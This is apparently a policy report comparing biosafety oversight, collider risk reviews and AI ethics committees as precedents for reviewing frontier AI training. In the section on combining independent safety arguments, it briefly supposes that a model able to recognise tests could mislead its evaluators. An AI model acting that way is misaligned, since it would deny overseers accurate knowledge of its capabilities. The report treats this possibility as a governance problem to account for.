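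The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a national panel, advised NIH on hard cases. It began as a group of scientists, and the government later added members from fields such as law and ethics. The panel met in public. It reviewed the frost-bacteria trial that a court later stopped under NEPA, and from the late 1980s it also reviewed proposed trials that would put engineered genes into patients. NIH proposed ending this review of gene trials in 2018 and ended it in 2019, partly because the FDA already regulated the same trials. Local committees now make most of the decisions.

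### What a biosafety committee can refuse

Each institution that receives NIH funding for this kind of research must have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews biological research for danger to workers, the public and the environment. A checklist from NIH (2014) calls for at least five members, who together must understand the technology and be able to judge its risks. Two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community, whereas an IRB needs only one outsider.

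The committee mainly checks that the researchers have chosen the right containment. American laboratories use four biosafety levels.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless to healthy adults, such as laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary bench work, handwashing |
| 2 | Cause moderate disease, such as salmonella | Restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that creates droplets |
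| 3 | Can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis | Air that flows inward, double doors, all open work in cabinets |
| 4 | Often fatal and hard to treat, such as Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, loosely based its 2023 "AI Safety Levels" on biosafety levels. Biosafety levels work because researchers usually know how dangerous an organism is before they alter it. They start from the level for the natural organism and ask whether the planned change could make it more dangerous.

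Most covered experiments can start once the local committee approves them, and some low-risk ones need only a notice. The most dangerous also need federal approval. Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU, 2026) gives two examples in a guide for its researchers. Scientists need permission from the committee and the director of NIH to give a microbe resistance to a drug if the microbe isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally. They need permission from the committee and NIH's Office of Science Policy to work with genes for an extremely potent toxin.

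A committee can require better training or a higher biosafety level before it approves a project. Nova Southeastern University warns its staff that if an institution breaks the NIH guidelines, NIH can suspend or end funding for all research there that falls under them, or insist on approving each project itself. Researchers therefore have a reason to care whether other laboratories at their institution follow the rules.

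The committee, however, asks whether the organism will stay in the laboratory, and normally leaves others to decide whether the experiment is worth doing or whether someone could misuse the results. The policy researcher Sara Jordan has proposed an AI committee modelled on these bodies, but a committee that copied their questions exactly would check a developer's security and overlook what customers might do with the model.

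NIH is now rewriting the system. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), committees would review work on natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. The rules would cover all such work at any institution that receives any NIH money, including privately funded work. NIH's comparison of the old and proposed rules (2026) shows that the draft also loosens some controls. A single committee member could approve certain low-risk experiments, and committees could lower the containment for some moderately dangerous organisms without asking NIH. In return, institutions would have to post all their incident reports online. NIH took comments until October 2026.

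### Making pathogens more dangerous on purpose

In 2012, two research teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which natural mutations health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon. People call such research "gain-of-function" because it gives an organism a new or stronger trait.

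Two incidents in 2014 added to the concern. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in an FDA cold room. That October, the government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), NIH identified 21 projects that included such experiments.

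The pause ended in 2017, when HHS adopted a special review for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are highly contagious and dangerous pathogens that someone has made more contagious or dangerous. Before funding a project that it "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use one, an agency such as NIH had to refer the project to a departmental panel. The panel asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could work safely, and whether a safer method could answer the same question as well. It then made a recommendation, which the funding agency did not have to follow.

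HHS counts only four projects that went through this review. In 2018 the panel accepted two bird flu projects that the pause had interrupted, with changes to reduce the risks. It rejected the enhanced-pathogen parts of two others, one referred in 2019 and one in 2024. The 2024 project received no funding at all. GAO reports instead that the panel found the 2019 project acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH then funded a version that used other methods. In both accounts, the enhanced-pathogen work received no money.

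Four reviews in seven years seems very few. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that over roughly the same period NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving a short list of especially dangerous agents. Most of them presumably did not try to make anything more contagious, so the comparison doesn't prove that officials missed dangerous work. But the panel could review only what the funding agencies sent it, and HHS did not publish the members' names or how they applied the criteria. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats over this research, which is a fair reason to withhold names but a weaker one for withholding members' qualifications.

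### How work escaped review

Research needed review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous result. One expert told GAO that this phrase could mean that such a result was more likely than not, or that it was certain. NIH considered the criteria clear, yet its infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. GAO asked HHS in 2023 to define the phrase, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

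Definitions of which research needed special review left other gaps. EcoHealth Alliance, a research group in New York, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses, partly by building *chimeras*, viruses that combine parts of different viruses. NIH decided that the special review did not apply, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect humans and NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to people. After the group reported that it had built SARS-like chimeras, NIH added a condition that it stop if they grew much faster than expected. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report such growth promptly. EcoHealth disputed this.

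Officials could hardly have referred a virus for review as a pandemic threat before anyone knew it could infect people, and the research was done partly to find that out. A rule that applied only to AI models with known dangerous abilities would have the same problem, because developers would discover some of those abilities during the project the rule was meant to cover.

Under a separate law-based scheme, the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that hold a listed organism or toxin must register with the government and submit to inspections, whoever funds their work. A list is much clearer than a forecast, but it can lag behind events. In 2021 an official at one institution voluntarily told the CDC about a plan to alter the COVID-19 virus, which was not on the list. The CDC then listed chimeras that combine that virus with the original SARS virus. The next year, Boston University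 researchers reported a chimera of two COVID-19 strains, which the new entry did not cover.

The CDC kept the COVID-19 virus itself off the select agent list because listing it would have required hospitals to report every positive sample and allowed only registered laboratories to work on treatments. The law permitted emergency exemptions, but for no more than 60 days. A frontier AI rule could create a similar conflict if developers urgently needed a restricted model to find and fix security flaws.

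The largest gap in oversight was privately funded research. The 2017 review covered only research seeking HHS money, and the department had no authority over private laboratories unless they worked with select agents. White House officials had written the rules on the understanding that the government paid for most enhanced-pathogen research, but they could not tell GAO how much was privately funded. That assumption would be wrong for AI, since private companies pay for most frontier training.

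### The ban of 2026

The Biden administration tried to close some of these gaps with a broader policy in May 2024. It would have merged the 2017 review with the rules on *dual-use research* (legitimate work whose results someone could use to cause harm). The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes uncertainty over whether the policy would take effect as planned in May 2025. On 5 May, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

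The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year and was issued on 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it defeat vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, which existing immune defences might not recognise.

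Projects that merely could produce such an outcome go to a new national review body, which should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. The body must provide its members' names, and they must have no conflicts of interest. Researchers make the first judgment about their own work and attest to it in writing. The body may audit up to a quarter of the cases they judged to pose no problem, and violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Researchers who unexpectedly get a dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

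The stopping rule and the audits would be useful in AI. The trigger is less promising because it still depends on phrases without numbers. A "substantial risk" means a ban, a "non-trivial likelihood" means a review, and a result that experts think "highly unlikely" needs neither. Two honest scientists could place the same experiment in different categories. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, said the policy could be too lenient or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

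There is already some evidence that the policy could be too strict. Huxiu reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also stopped some antibody research with no direct link to altering pathogens. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from the University of Minnesota research centre CIDRAP, includes a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that the policy will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The 2017 rules caught four projects and the suspension caught 40 in its first year, but neither number shows how many projects were dangerous enough to stop.

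Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and the suspension continues until the guidance and the new review procedures are in place. The suspension does not cover private research, but institutions that take federal life sciences money must report any dangerous work they do with other funding. The policy's drafters acknowledged that stopping dangerous work everywhere would require new legislation.

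The rules also left out most AI. They prohibit using a computer to design a new pathogen, or building software that can, only if a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns is involved. Otherwise, they apply once a scientist proposes to make the organism. Starting there is sensible if only well-run laboratories can turn a design into a virus, but it does little about people who would never apply for a grant. The White House promised a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

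It is hard to say whether any of this review has made the public safer. GAO interviewed eight experts. Seven could not identify an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, while the eighth believed it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. They split evenly on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses. Regulators have weighed the benefits and risks for more than a decade without agreement on the size of either.

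### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory were preparing to start a machine that would smash gold nuclei together. *Scientific American* published an exchange of letters about whether it might cause a disaster, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. They considered whether the collisions might create a small black hole, make empty space collapse into a different state, or produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

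Their best evidence was the Moon's survival under cosmic rays of comparable energy. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would move through the Moon at high speed and might break up before it did any harm, while one made in a head-on collision between two beams could come to rest. A team at CERN therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Some slow strangelets from those collisions would fall into stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. Such reasoning produced the upper bound on the risk, one in 500 million per year, that Parson used to rework Posner's cost-benefit analysis.

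CERN later did its own safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, the machine at issue in the Hawaii lawsuit. Five physicists, most of them on CERN's staff, concluded in 2008 that it was safe. They expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate at once. If such black holes did not evaporate, cosmic rays would already have made them inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, and astronomers still observe such stars.

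In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, argued that the earlier assurances about the Brookhaven machine were inadequate because their risk bounds were not small for a catastrophe of that size, judged either by standard risk analysis or by the limits accepted for other dangers to the public. A risk of one in 500 million per year is one in 50 million over ten years. With about six billion people alive at the time, that allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and no regulator would approve an experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. The physicists who offered this upper bound thought the real risk was far lower, but they had presented the bound as reassuring.

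Kent also objected that theoretical physicists and administrators had chosen the standard of safety themselves, without involving the public or risk management professionals. This seems right. Physicists are the best people to estimate whether a strangelet could form, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk everyone else should accept, especially when they want to use the machine. An AI review could have technical experts estimate the danger and a public authority set the acceptable level of risk in advance.

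### When the safety argument might be wrong

There is a deeper problem with very small estimates of risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability is only as good as the reasoning behind it. The theory could be false, the model could omit something important, or someone could make an arithmetical mistake. To find the overall risk, one has to add the danger that remains if the reasoning fails:

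P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 10⁻⁹ chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that one such argument in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster would be 10⁻³ if this one did. These are invented numbers, but they show how the formula works:

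P(harm) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so more precise calculations would hardly reduce it. If the physicists lowered their estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵, the total would still be about one in a million.

Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released fifteen million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute little to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

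*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists never published odds for a black hole disaster there, but Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's five reviewers, gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Nobody can be nearly that confident that an argument contains no mistake, so the figure is a poor guide to the overall risk.

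The formula's weak point is that there is usually no good way to estimate the chance of harm if the argument is flawed. A flaw in the safety argument doesn't make the collider dangerous, so that chance may be just as low as if the argument were sound, in which case the second term almost disappears. The formula also applies to warnings. Someone who argues that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe should allow for the possibility that the argument is wrong and the danger much smaller.

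Another objection is that this reasoning could block nearly anything, since a critic can always imagine a mistake and a terrible result. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which someone exploits a tiny probability by attaching an enormous loss to it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection doesn't currently apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss the risk without an assessment, but it doesn't help a board decide how to treat an ordinary training run, whose danger most experts might rate as very low.

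The formula is most useful for judging an assessment that declares an AI project safe. Suppose a company tests its next model partway through training, finds no relevant ability, and puts the chance that the model will help someone carry out a mass poisoning at one in a million. A reviewer might think there is a 5 percent chance that the tests missed something, and a one in 1,000 chance of an attack if they did. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, fifty times the company's figure. Repeating the same tests would not reduce it much, because they would miss whatever they missed the first time.

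A second, independent argument can reduce the risk much more. In the collider example, a separate argument that was also wrong one time in 1,000 would leave a one in a million chance that both had failed, and the overall risk would fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. CERN's reviewers did something like this when they argued that black holes would evaporate and that, even if they didn't, the survival of stars was evidence of safety. An AI company could combine tests of what a model can do with evidence that its safeguards would stop an attacker. The two arguments would be less independent if the same team prepared both, or if a model able to recognise tests could mislead the people running them.

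Assessors still have reason to estimate probabilities numerically. Phillips-Robins (2022) pointed out in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that agencies have to decide one way or the other, and that a decision implies some view of the probabilities even if nobody writes them down. He recommended that agencies publish their estimates with a careful explanation in words, and not rely on the estimates alone when small probabilities of huge losses determine the result. For an AI assessment, that explanation should include the most likely ways in which the safety argument could fail.

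### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers can copy some of biology's physical containment. They can train and test a model on computers with no outside connection, limit who has access to it, and add protection if it shows dangerous abilities. Unlike most laboratory viruses, though, a model is a product meant for millions of people, and the company gives up much of the containment at release. A thief can also copy a model without physically removing anything. Biosafety rules therefore fit the months before release best, including any period when the company uses the model internally.

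Pathogen research is a closer match for AI development than collider physics is. The collider reviews depended on settled physics and a long natural record, and AI developers have no equivalent of either. Virologists know a good deal about families of viruses but still can't reliably predict what a particular change will do. AI developers can likewise learn from earlier models and still be surprised by the next one. Virologists deal with this by working in steps and stopping when a result is worse than expected, which an AI company could also do.

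Biosafety reviewers get much of their power from public funding, which frontier AI companies can do without. The Select Agent Program is a better legal precedent because it is based on a statute and applies regardless of who funds the research. An AI version would have to list capabilities or amounts of computation instead of organisms, and regulators would need to update the list much faster than the CDC updated its own.

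The commercial stakes are also much higher in AI. When the government paused 21 virus projects in 2014, some scientists lost time and money, but no large industry depended on the results. The biologists at Asilomar had even less to lose, because they agreed on rules in 1975, before most of them had investors. Genentech, the first major company built on gene splicing, opened the following year. AI developers already have products, customers and rivals, and every month of review could let a rival get ahead.

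## Ethics review of AI research where it has been tried

Since 2020, a large conference, a university, several companies and the Chinese government have each made some AI researchers submit their work to reviewers who consider harm to outsiders. These schemes test prior review for AI more directly than anything in biology or physics, because the reviewers were looking at algorithms. They differ mainly in how early the review happens and what the reviewers can withhold. For frontier AI, the most useful question is whether any of them ever changed or stopped a project that would have made AI more capable.

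### Impact statements at a conference

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, announced in early 2020 that authors must discuss the broader impact of their work in every submission. They had to cover ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. If a paper was very theoretical, they could write that the question did not apply.

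Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe how the conference used the statements. Reviewers checked whether authors had adequately addressed broader impacts, but the organisers did not reject papers for a poor statement alone. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and if its technical reviews were strong, the organisers sent it to a pool of ethics advisers.

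NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers that year, and 13 reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their impact statements or remove problematic data sets. More papers probably had ethical problems, since the advisers did not see those rejected on technical grounds.

A rejection from NeurIPS can hurt a researcher's career, but it comes after the experiments are over. The researcher can still post the paper online or send it to another conference. A company that trained a better model and published nothing about it would not go through the review at all.

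The 2020 statements were often poor. Ashurst and others found that authors had struggled with the task and that the quality of their reflections was patchy at best, according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2024). Other studies questioned whether authors had put in much effort beyond meeting the requirement.

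Prunkl and colleagues had expected this, partly because of an earlier experiment in Britain. A research funder asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list any environmental, health or social risks of their work. Very few mentioned effects on the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety, and some later told interviewers that they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields. AI researchers are in the same position, because they may know better than anyone what a new method can do, but that knowledge isn't enough to predict how criminals or employers will use it.

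A conference also has trouble enforcing a standard that its members don't share. Prunkl and colleagues give the example of a 2015 paper on internet censorship. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without telling them, to test which websites were blocked. After long debates, the programme committee of SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical objections. AI researchers have no agreed standard for when a method is too dangerous to publish, so a conference that tried to reject papers for that reason would probably have the same debate over each one.

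In 2021 NeurIPS relaxed the requirement by replacing the separate statement with a question about negative impacts in a longer checklist on responsible research. The checklist was meant to give authors more guidance and flexibility. According to Deng and colleagues, several other large AI conferences have introduced similar requirements.

### Stanford's condition for a grant

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place before research starts. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it worked with a grant programme at a large AI institute on campus. Researchers had to complete the review before the programme released money for their project. The founders tied the review to funding because most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB approval, but researchers often seek funding.

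Applicants attach a statement of at least a page to their grant proposal, describing the project's risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. The founders added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

The grant programme first judges proposals on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the ethics panel. The panel's members come from departments including computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology. At least two of them read each proposal and score their concern about it from 1 to 5. Applicants never see the scores. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most.

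Some applicants get comments and immediate clearance. Others have to respond to the panel's concerns, by email or in a meeting, and may go through several rounds. As a last resort, the panel can recommend that the programme not fund a project, but the programme makes the final decision. Researchers whose projects go ahead must revisit their ethics plans in a yearly report to the programme.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for a response on all six large-grant proposals and ten of the seed proposals. It eventually supported all 41 because it judged that the researchers had suitable plans for dealing with the risks.

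One of the large projects was a plan to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might focus on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the system for use with a teacher in the room and to consult experts on educational equity, and the panel approved the project.

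Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that came up in the 35 seed proposals. These were the most common.

| Issue | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or participants | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
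| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel raised at least one new issue for 26 of the 35 projects. This is good evidence that outside readers notice things researchers miss, and it fits what happened with the nanoscientists. It doesn't show that the researchers acted on the issues the panel raised.

Bernstein and colleagues used a survey and interviews to study the ethics review process. Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered the survey, and in 58 percent of the responses they said the process had influenced the design of their research. All respondents were willing to go through it again, although 37 percent of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required.

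The 58 percent figure is weak evidence. A third of the projects did not reply, the researchers were judging their own behaviour, and nobody had asked about their attitudes beforehand. A few had applied to this programme because it included an ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most. The survey also left out the six large projects, all of which the panel had questioned.

In interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects, four could name something specific they had changed, and two of these described significant changes. One engineering team was thinking of rebuilding its study of people's well-being in buildings around protecting privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their plans later. Another researcher said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already finished. Many of the 58 percent who said the review had influenced their projects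 probably thought harder about them without doing much differently.

Reviewers could also control access to computing power. In January 2023 a task force set up at the request of Congress recommended that the US government consider effects on society when researchers apply to use a planned public computing resource for AI. Such control would give reviewers strong influence over university researchers, who seldom have enough computing time, but none over a frontier developer with its own data centres.

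### Review boards inside companies

Some organisations have set up committees to review the algorithms they build or buy. Most of these committees appear to consist of the organisation's own staff, unlike the panels of outsiders that Google and Axon convened. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call these committees algorithm review boards. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits.

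Eight of the 17 people worked somewhere with such a board. Four of the boards were in healthcare, two in finance, one in government and one at a technology company. Five of them, all in healthcare or finance, could decide whether an algorithm went ahead. The technology company's board read documentation as part of the release process but had no power to decide anything.

Some of the boards with real authority worked quickly. At one financial firm, a low-risk algorithm could get approval almost immediately and a complicated one in two weeks to a month. Approval of an algorithm for use with electronic health records, however, could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

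Ten interviewees said review worked best when it was part of something the organisation already did. Banks, for instance, already employed people to check their financial models for errors, and reviewing algorithms was a natural extension of that job. Six mentioned support from senior managers, which some of the six considered the most important factor. The most common obstacle, named by 13 people, was the conflict with profit. Seven said colleagues saw review as a way to lose money because it slowed development.

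Almost none of the interviewees could say how to tell whether a board was succeeding. Some counted the algorithms they had reviewed or the problems they had caught, and one suggested that not being sued might be a sign of success. One interviewee said that people who do this work are often among the first to lose their jobs, because preventing a failure leaves no visible result.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective ways for an organisation to govern its own use of AI. They may be right, but their evidence consists of practitioners' impressions of their own employers, and the researchers recruited some of these practitioners at a conference on fairness in algorithms. Nobody compared algorithms that went through a board with similar ones that didn't.

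The result is also hard to apply to frontier AI. Hospitals and banks have long had outside regulators, and a manager who overrules an internal board may later have to explain why. Frontier developers are more like the technology company in the sample, where the board could only advise. Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers who worked at private companies and published their results. They said their organisations put innovation and speed first and gave them little help in assessing the effects of their research, even though it often goes into products quickly.

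### China's mandatory committees

China legally requires ethics review of some AI research, whoever funds it. The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025 translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) set out the general rules, which took effect on 1 December 2023. Universities, companies and other organisations working in fields such as medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches on sensitive ethical questions.

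A committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, people with a background in ethics or law, and members from outside the organisation. Two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision. The committee can refuse a project, or suspend or end one it has approved.

Some projects need a second review after the committee has approved them. A government department appoints at least five experts from outside that committee to carry it out. The 2023 list of projects that need this second review has seven kinds. Four are biological or medical, such as growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, and three involve developing certain AI and human-machine systems.

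The government published a draft of separate rules for AI in August 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of that draft, describes the committees' purposes as confirming that a technology does not endanger people's lives and does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

Ten Chinese government departments issued the final version of the trial measures for ethical review on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the announcement on 3 April. The measures took effect as soon as they were issued. As of late 2026, the 2023 rules still apply to anything the new measures leave out.

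Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of the final text. The rules cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks in areas such as life and health, human dignity or public order. Their scope is much broader than that of the American Common Rule.

Suppose the hypothetical company with the four-month training run were Chinese. Before starting, the project's leader would have to give the committee a plan describing the algorithms, data sources, tests and expected uses, along with an assessment of the ethical risks and a plan for emergencies. The committee would consider, among other things, whether the project's benefits justified its risks, whether users could control the system, and whether it protected privacy and avoided discrimination. It would normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for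 changes or reject it. The company could appeal the decision to the same committee within three working days.

A company without a suitable committee can use an outside "service center", which local authorities or ministries may set up. The same center cannot conduct both the first and second reviews of a project. This is a sensible precaution, but a company that has its own committee still appoints it.

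The AI projects that need a second review are those to develop:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

The experts normally have another 30 days, so the two reviews could take about two months. The committee then bases its final decision on the experts' opinion. It must usually check on the project at least every six months.

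A general-purpose chatbot could easily come under the second category, because millions of people might ask it about politics. But the ability to plan cyberattacks would not put a model on the list. The categories reflect the Chinese government's concern with political stability as well as safety, so a country that wanted to copy the system to deal with catastrophic risks would need a different list.

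A project may also be exempt from the second review if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under China's rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and those rules include ethical requirements. In its explanation of the measures, the industry ministry describes this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Chinese developers already have to file many public chatbots with the authorities, so the exemption could cover many of the country's most capable models. But that filing applies to services offered to the public and comes much later than the decision to train a model. The measures don't specify whether a company can skip the second review before training because it expects to file the finished product.

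Under the 2023 rules, when the experts judge whether the committee's opinion was reasonable, they are supposed to consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science as well as safety. This could make them reluctant to hold back a model that seemed important for competing with American companies.

The 2023 rules list several violations, including starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved and obtaining approval by fraud. The organisation that did the research is mainly responsible for investigating them, unless its leaders are suspected. For penalties, the 2026 measures refer to existing laws on data, cybersecurity and scientific research.

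The public evidence so far is mostly about setting the system up. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 in regions with national AI pilot zones. The participants were to help organisations form committees, carry out reviews and turn what they learned into technical standards. In August The Beijing News reported that the ministry was organising this work in several cities. Neither report mentions a project that reviewers refused or a company that the government punished.

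Some Chinese experts think the system is not working well yet. In November 2026 Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that ethical principles were hard to put into practice because they lacked concrete standards of measurement, according to Science and Technology Daily. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that review committees varied widely in ability. Liu was talking about medical research, where Chinese institutions have much more experience of ethics review than in AI.

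A committee could turn down a training run without anyone outside the company and the government hearing about it, so a lack of reported refusals does not prove that there were none. Organisations must register their committees and listed projects with the government and send it annual reports, but the rules do not require them to publish individual decisions.

### What happened to capabilities research

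None of these accounts describes reviewers stopping a project because it would have made AI too capable. The conference rejected four papers, but the research was already done. Several hospital and bank boards could block an algorithm, but they were judging whether it was fit for use in their own organisation, and blocking it there would not have kept others from using the underlying method.

Stanford's panel had the best opportunity to intervene, and one of its cases involved a capability that others might misuse. A team wanted to build AI models that analyse satellite images and similar data for environmental purposes. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to build their own. The panellists were not fully convinced. They pointed out that naming a danger does not prevent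 it, and suggested that the team study how people in each area were already under surveillance. They then cleared the project without asking for a reply.

The team's argument is similar to one that frontier developers often make, that somebody else will build the model anyway. The panel had no good way to test it, because its members had only the proposal and their own knowledge, and no information about what foreign intelligence agencies could already do. A board for frontier AI would need much better evidence to accept or reject such a claim.

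Approving all 41 projects may still have been the right decision. Most university grants pay for work that is far less dangerous than training a frontier model, and the panel aimed to improve projects rather than filter them. Some researchers may also have dropped risky ideas before they applied. One engineer told the interviewers that the team had spent time thinking up bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Defenders of IRBs claim that their boards also make researchers more careful before they submit a project.

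The link between review and resources would be the easiest part of Stanford's scheme to copy. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a similar review to decisions about resources, such as hiring. A frontier developer could withhold computing time for a large training run until its reviewers had finished. But the executives deciding whether to wait for the reviewers would usually want the new model themselves, whereas the people who controlled the money at Stanford did not stand to profit from the research.

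## Deciding which AI work must be reviewed

Researchers who wanted a grant sent their projects to Stanford's ethics panel, so the panel did not have to look for them. A frontier developer that pays for its own research does not apply for grants, so a law would have to specify which of its projects need review. The rule has to apply early enough for review to influence the project, and it has to exempt the great majority of experiments, which could not hurt anyone.

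There are six main candidates for this trigger.

| Trigger | What a regulator observes | When | How a developer could evade it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Amount of calculation planned or used | Before training | Build on an existing model, or under-report | Cheaper methods, abilities added later |
| Spending or revenue | Budgets and accounts | Budgets before training, accounts after | Move costs to a partner | Cheap projects, rich companies with no sales |
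| Capability | Test results, or forecasts from an earlier model | Forecasts before training, tests during and after | Test half-heartedly | Abilities nobody tests for |
| Type of research | The stated aim and methods | At the proposal | Describe the work as something else | Unexpected results |
| Internal deployment | Who uses the model, and what it can access | After training, before release | Call the use "research" | Dangers during training |
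| Public release | The launch | At or just before launch | Keep the model in-house | Everything that happens before launch |

### Training compute

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute to determine which models they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to be as capable as the most advanced models, and therefore to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or being expected to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

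New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The two laws impose duties such as assessing risks and publishing safety rules. Neither requires developers to get permission before training, but a law that did could use the same kind of threshold.

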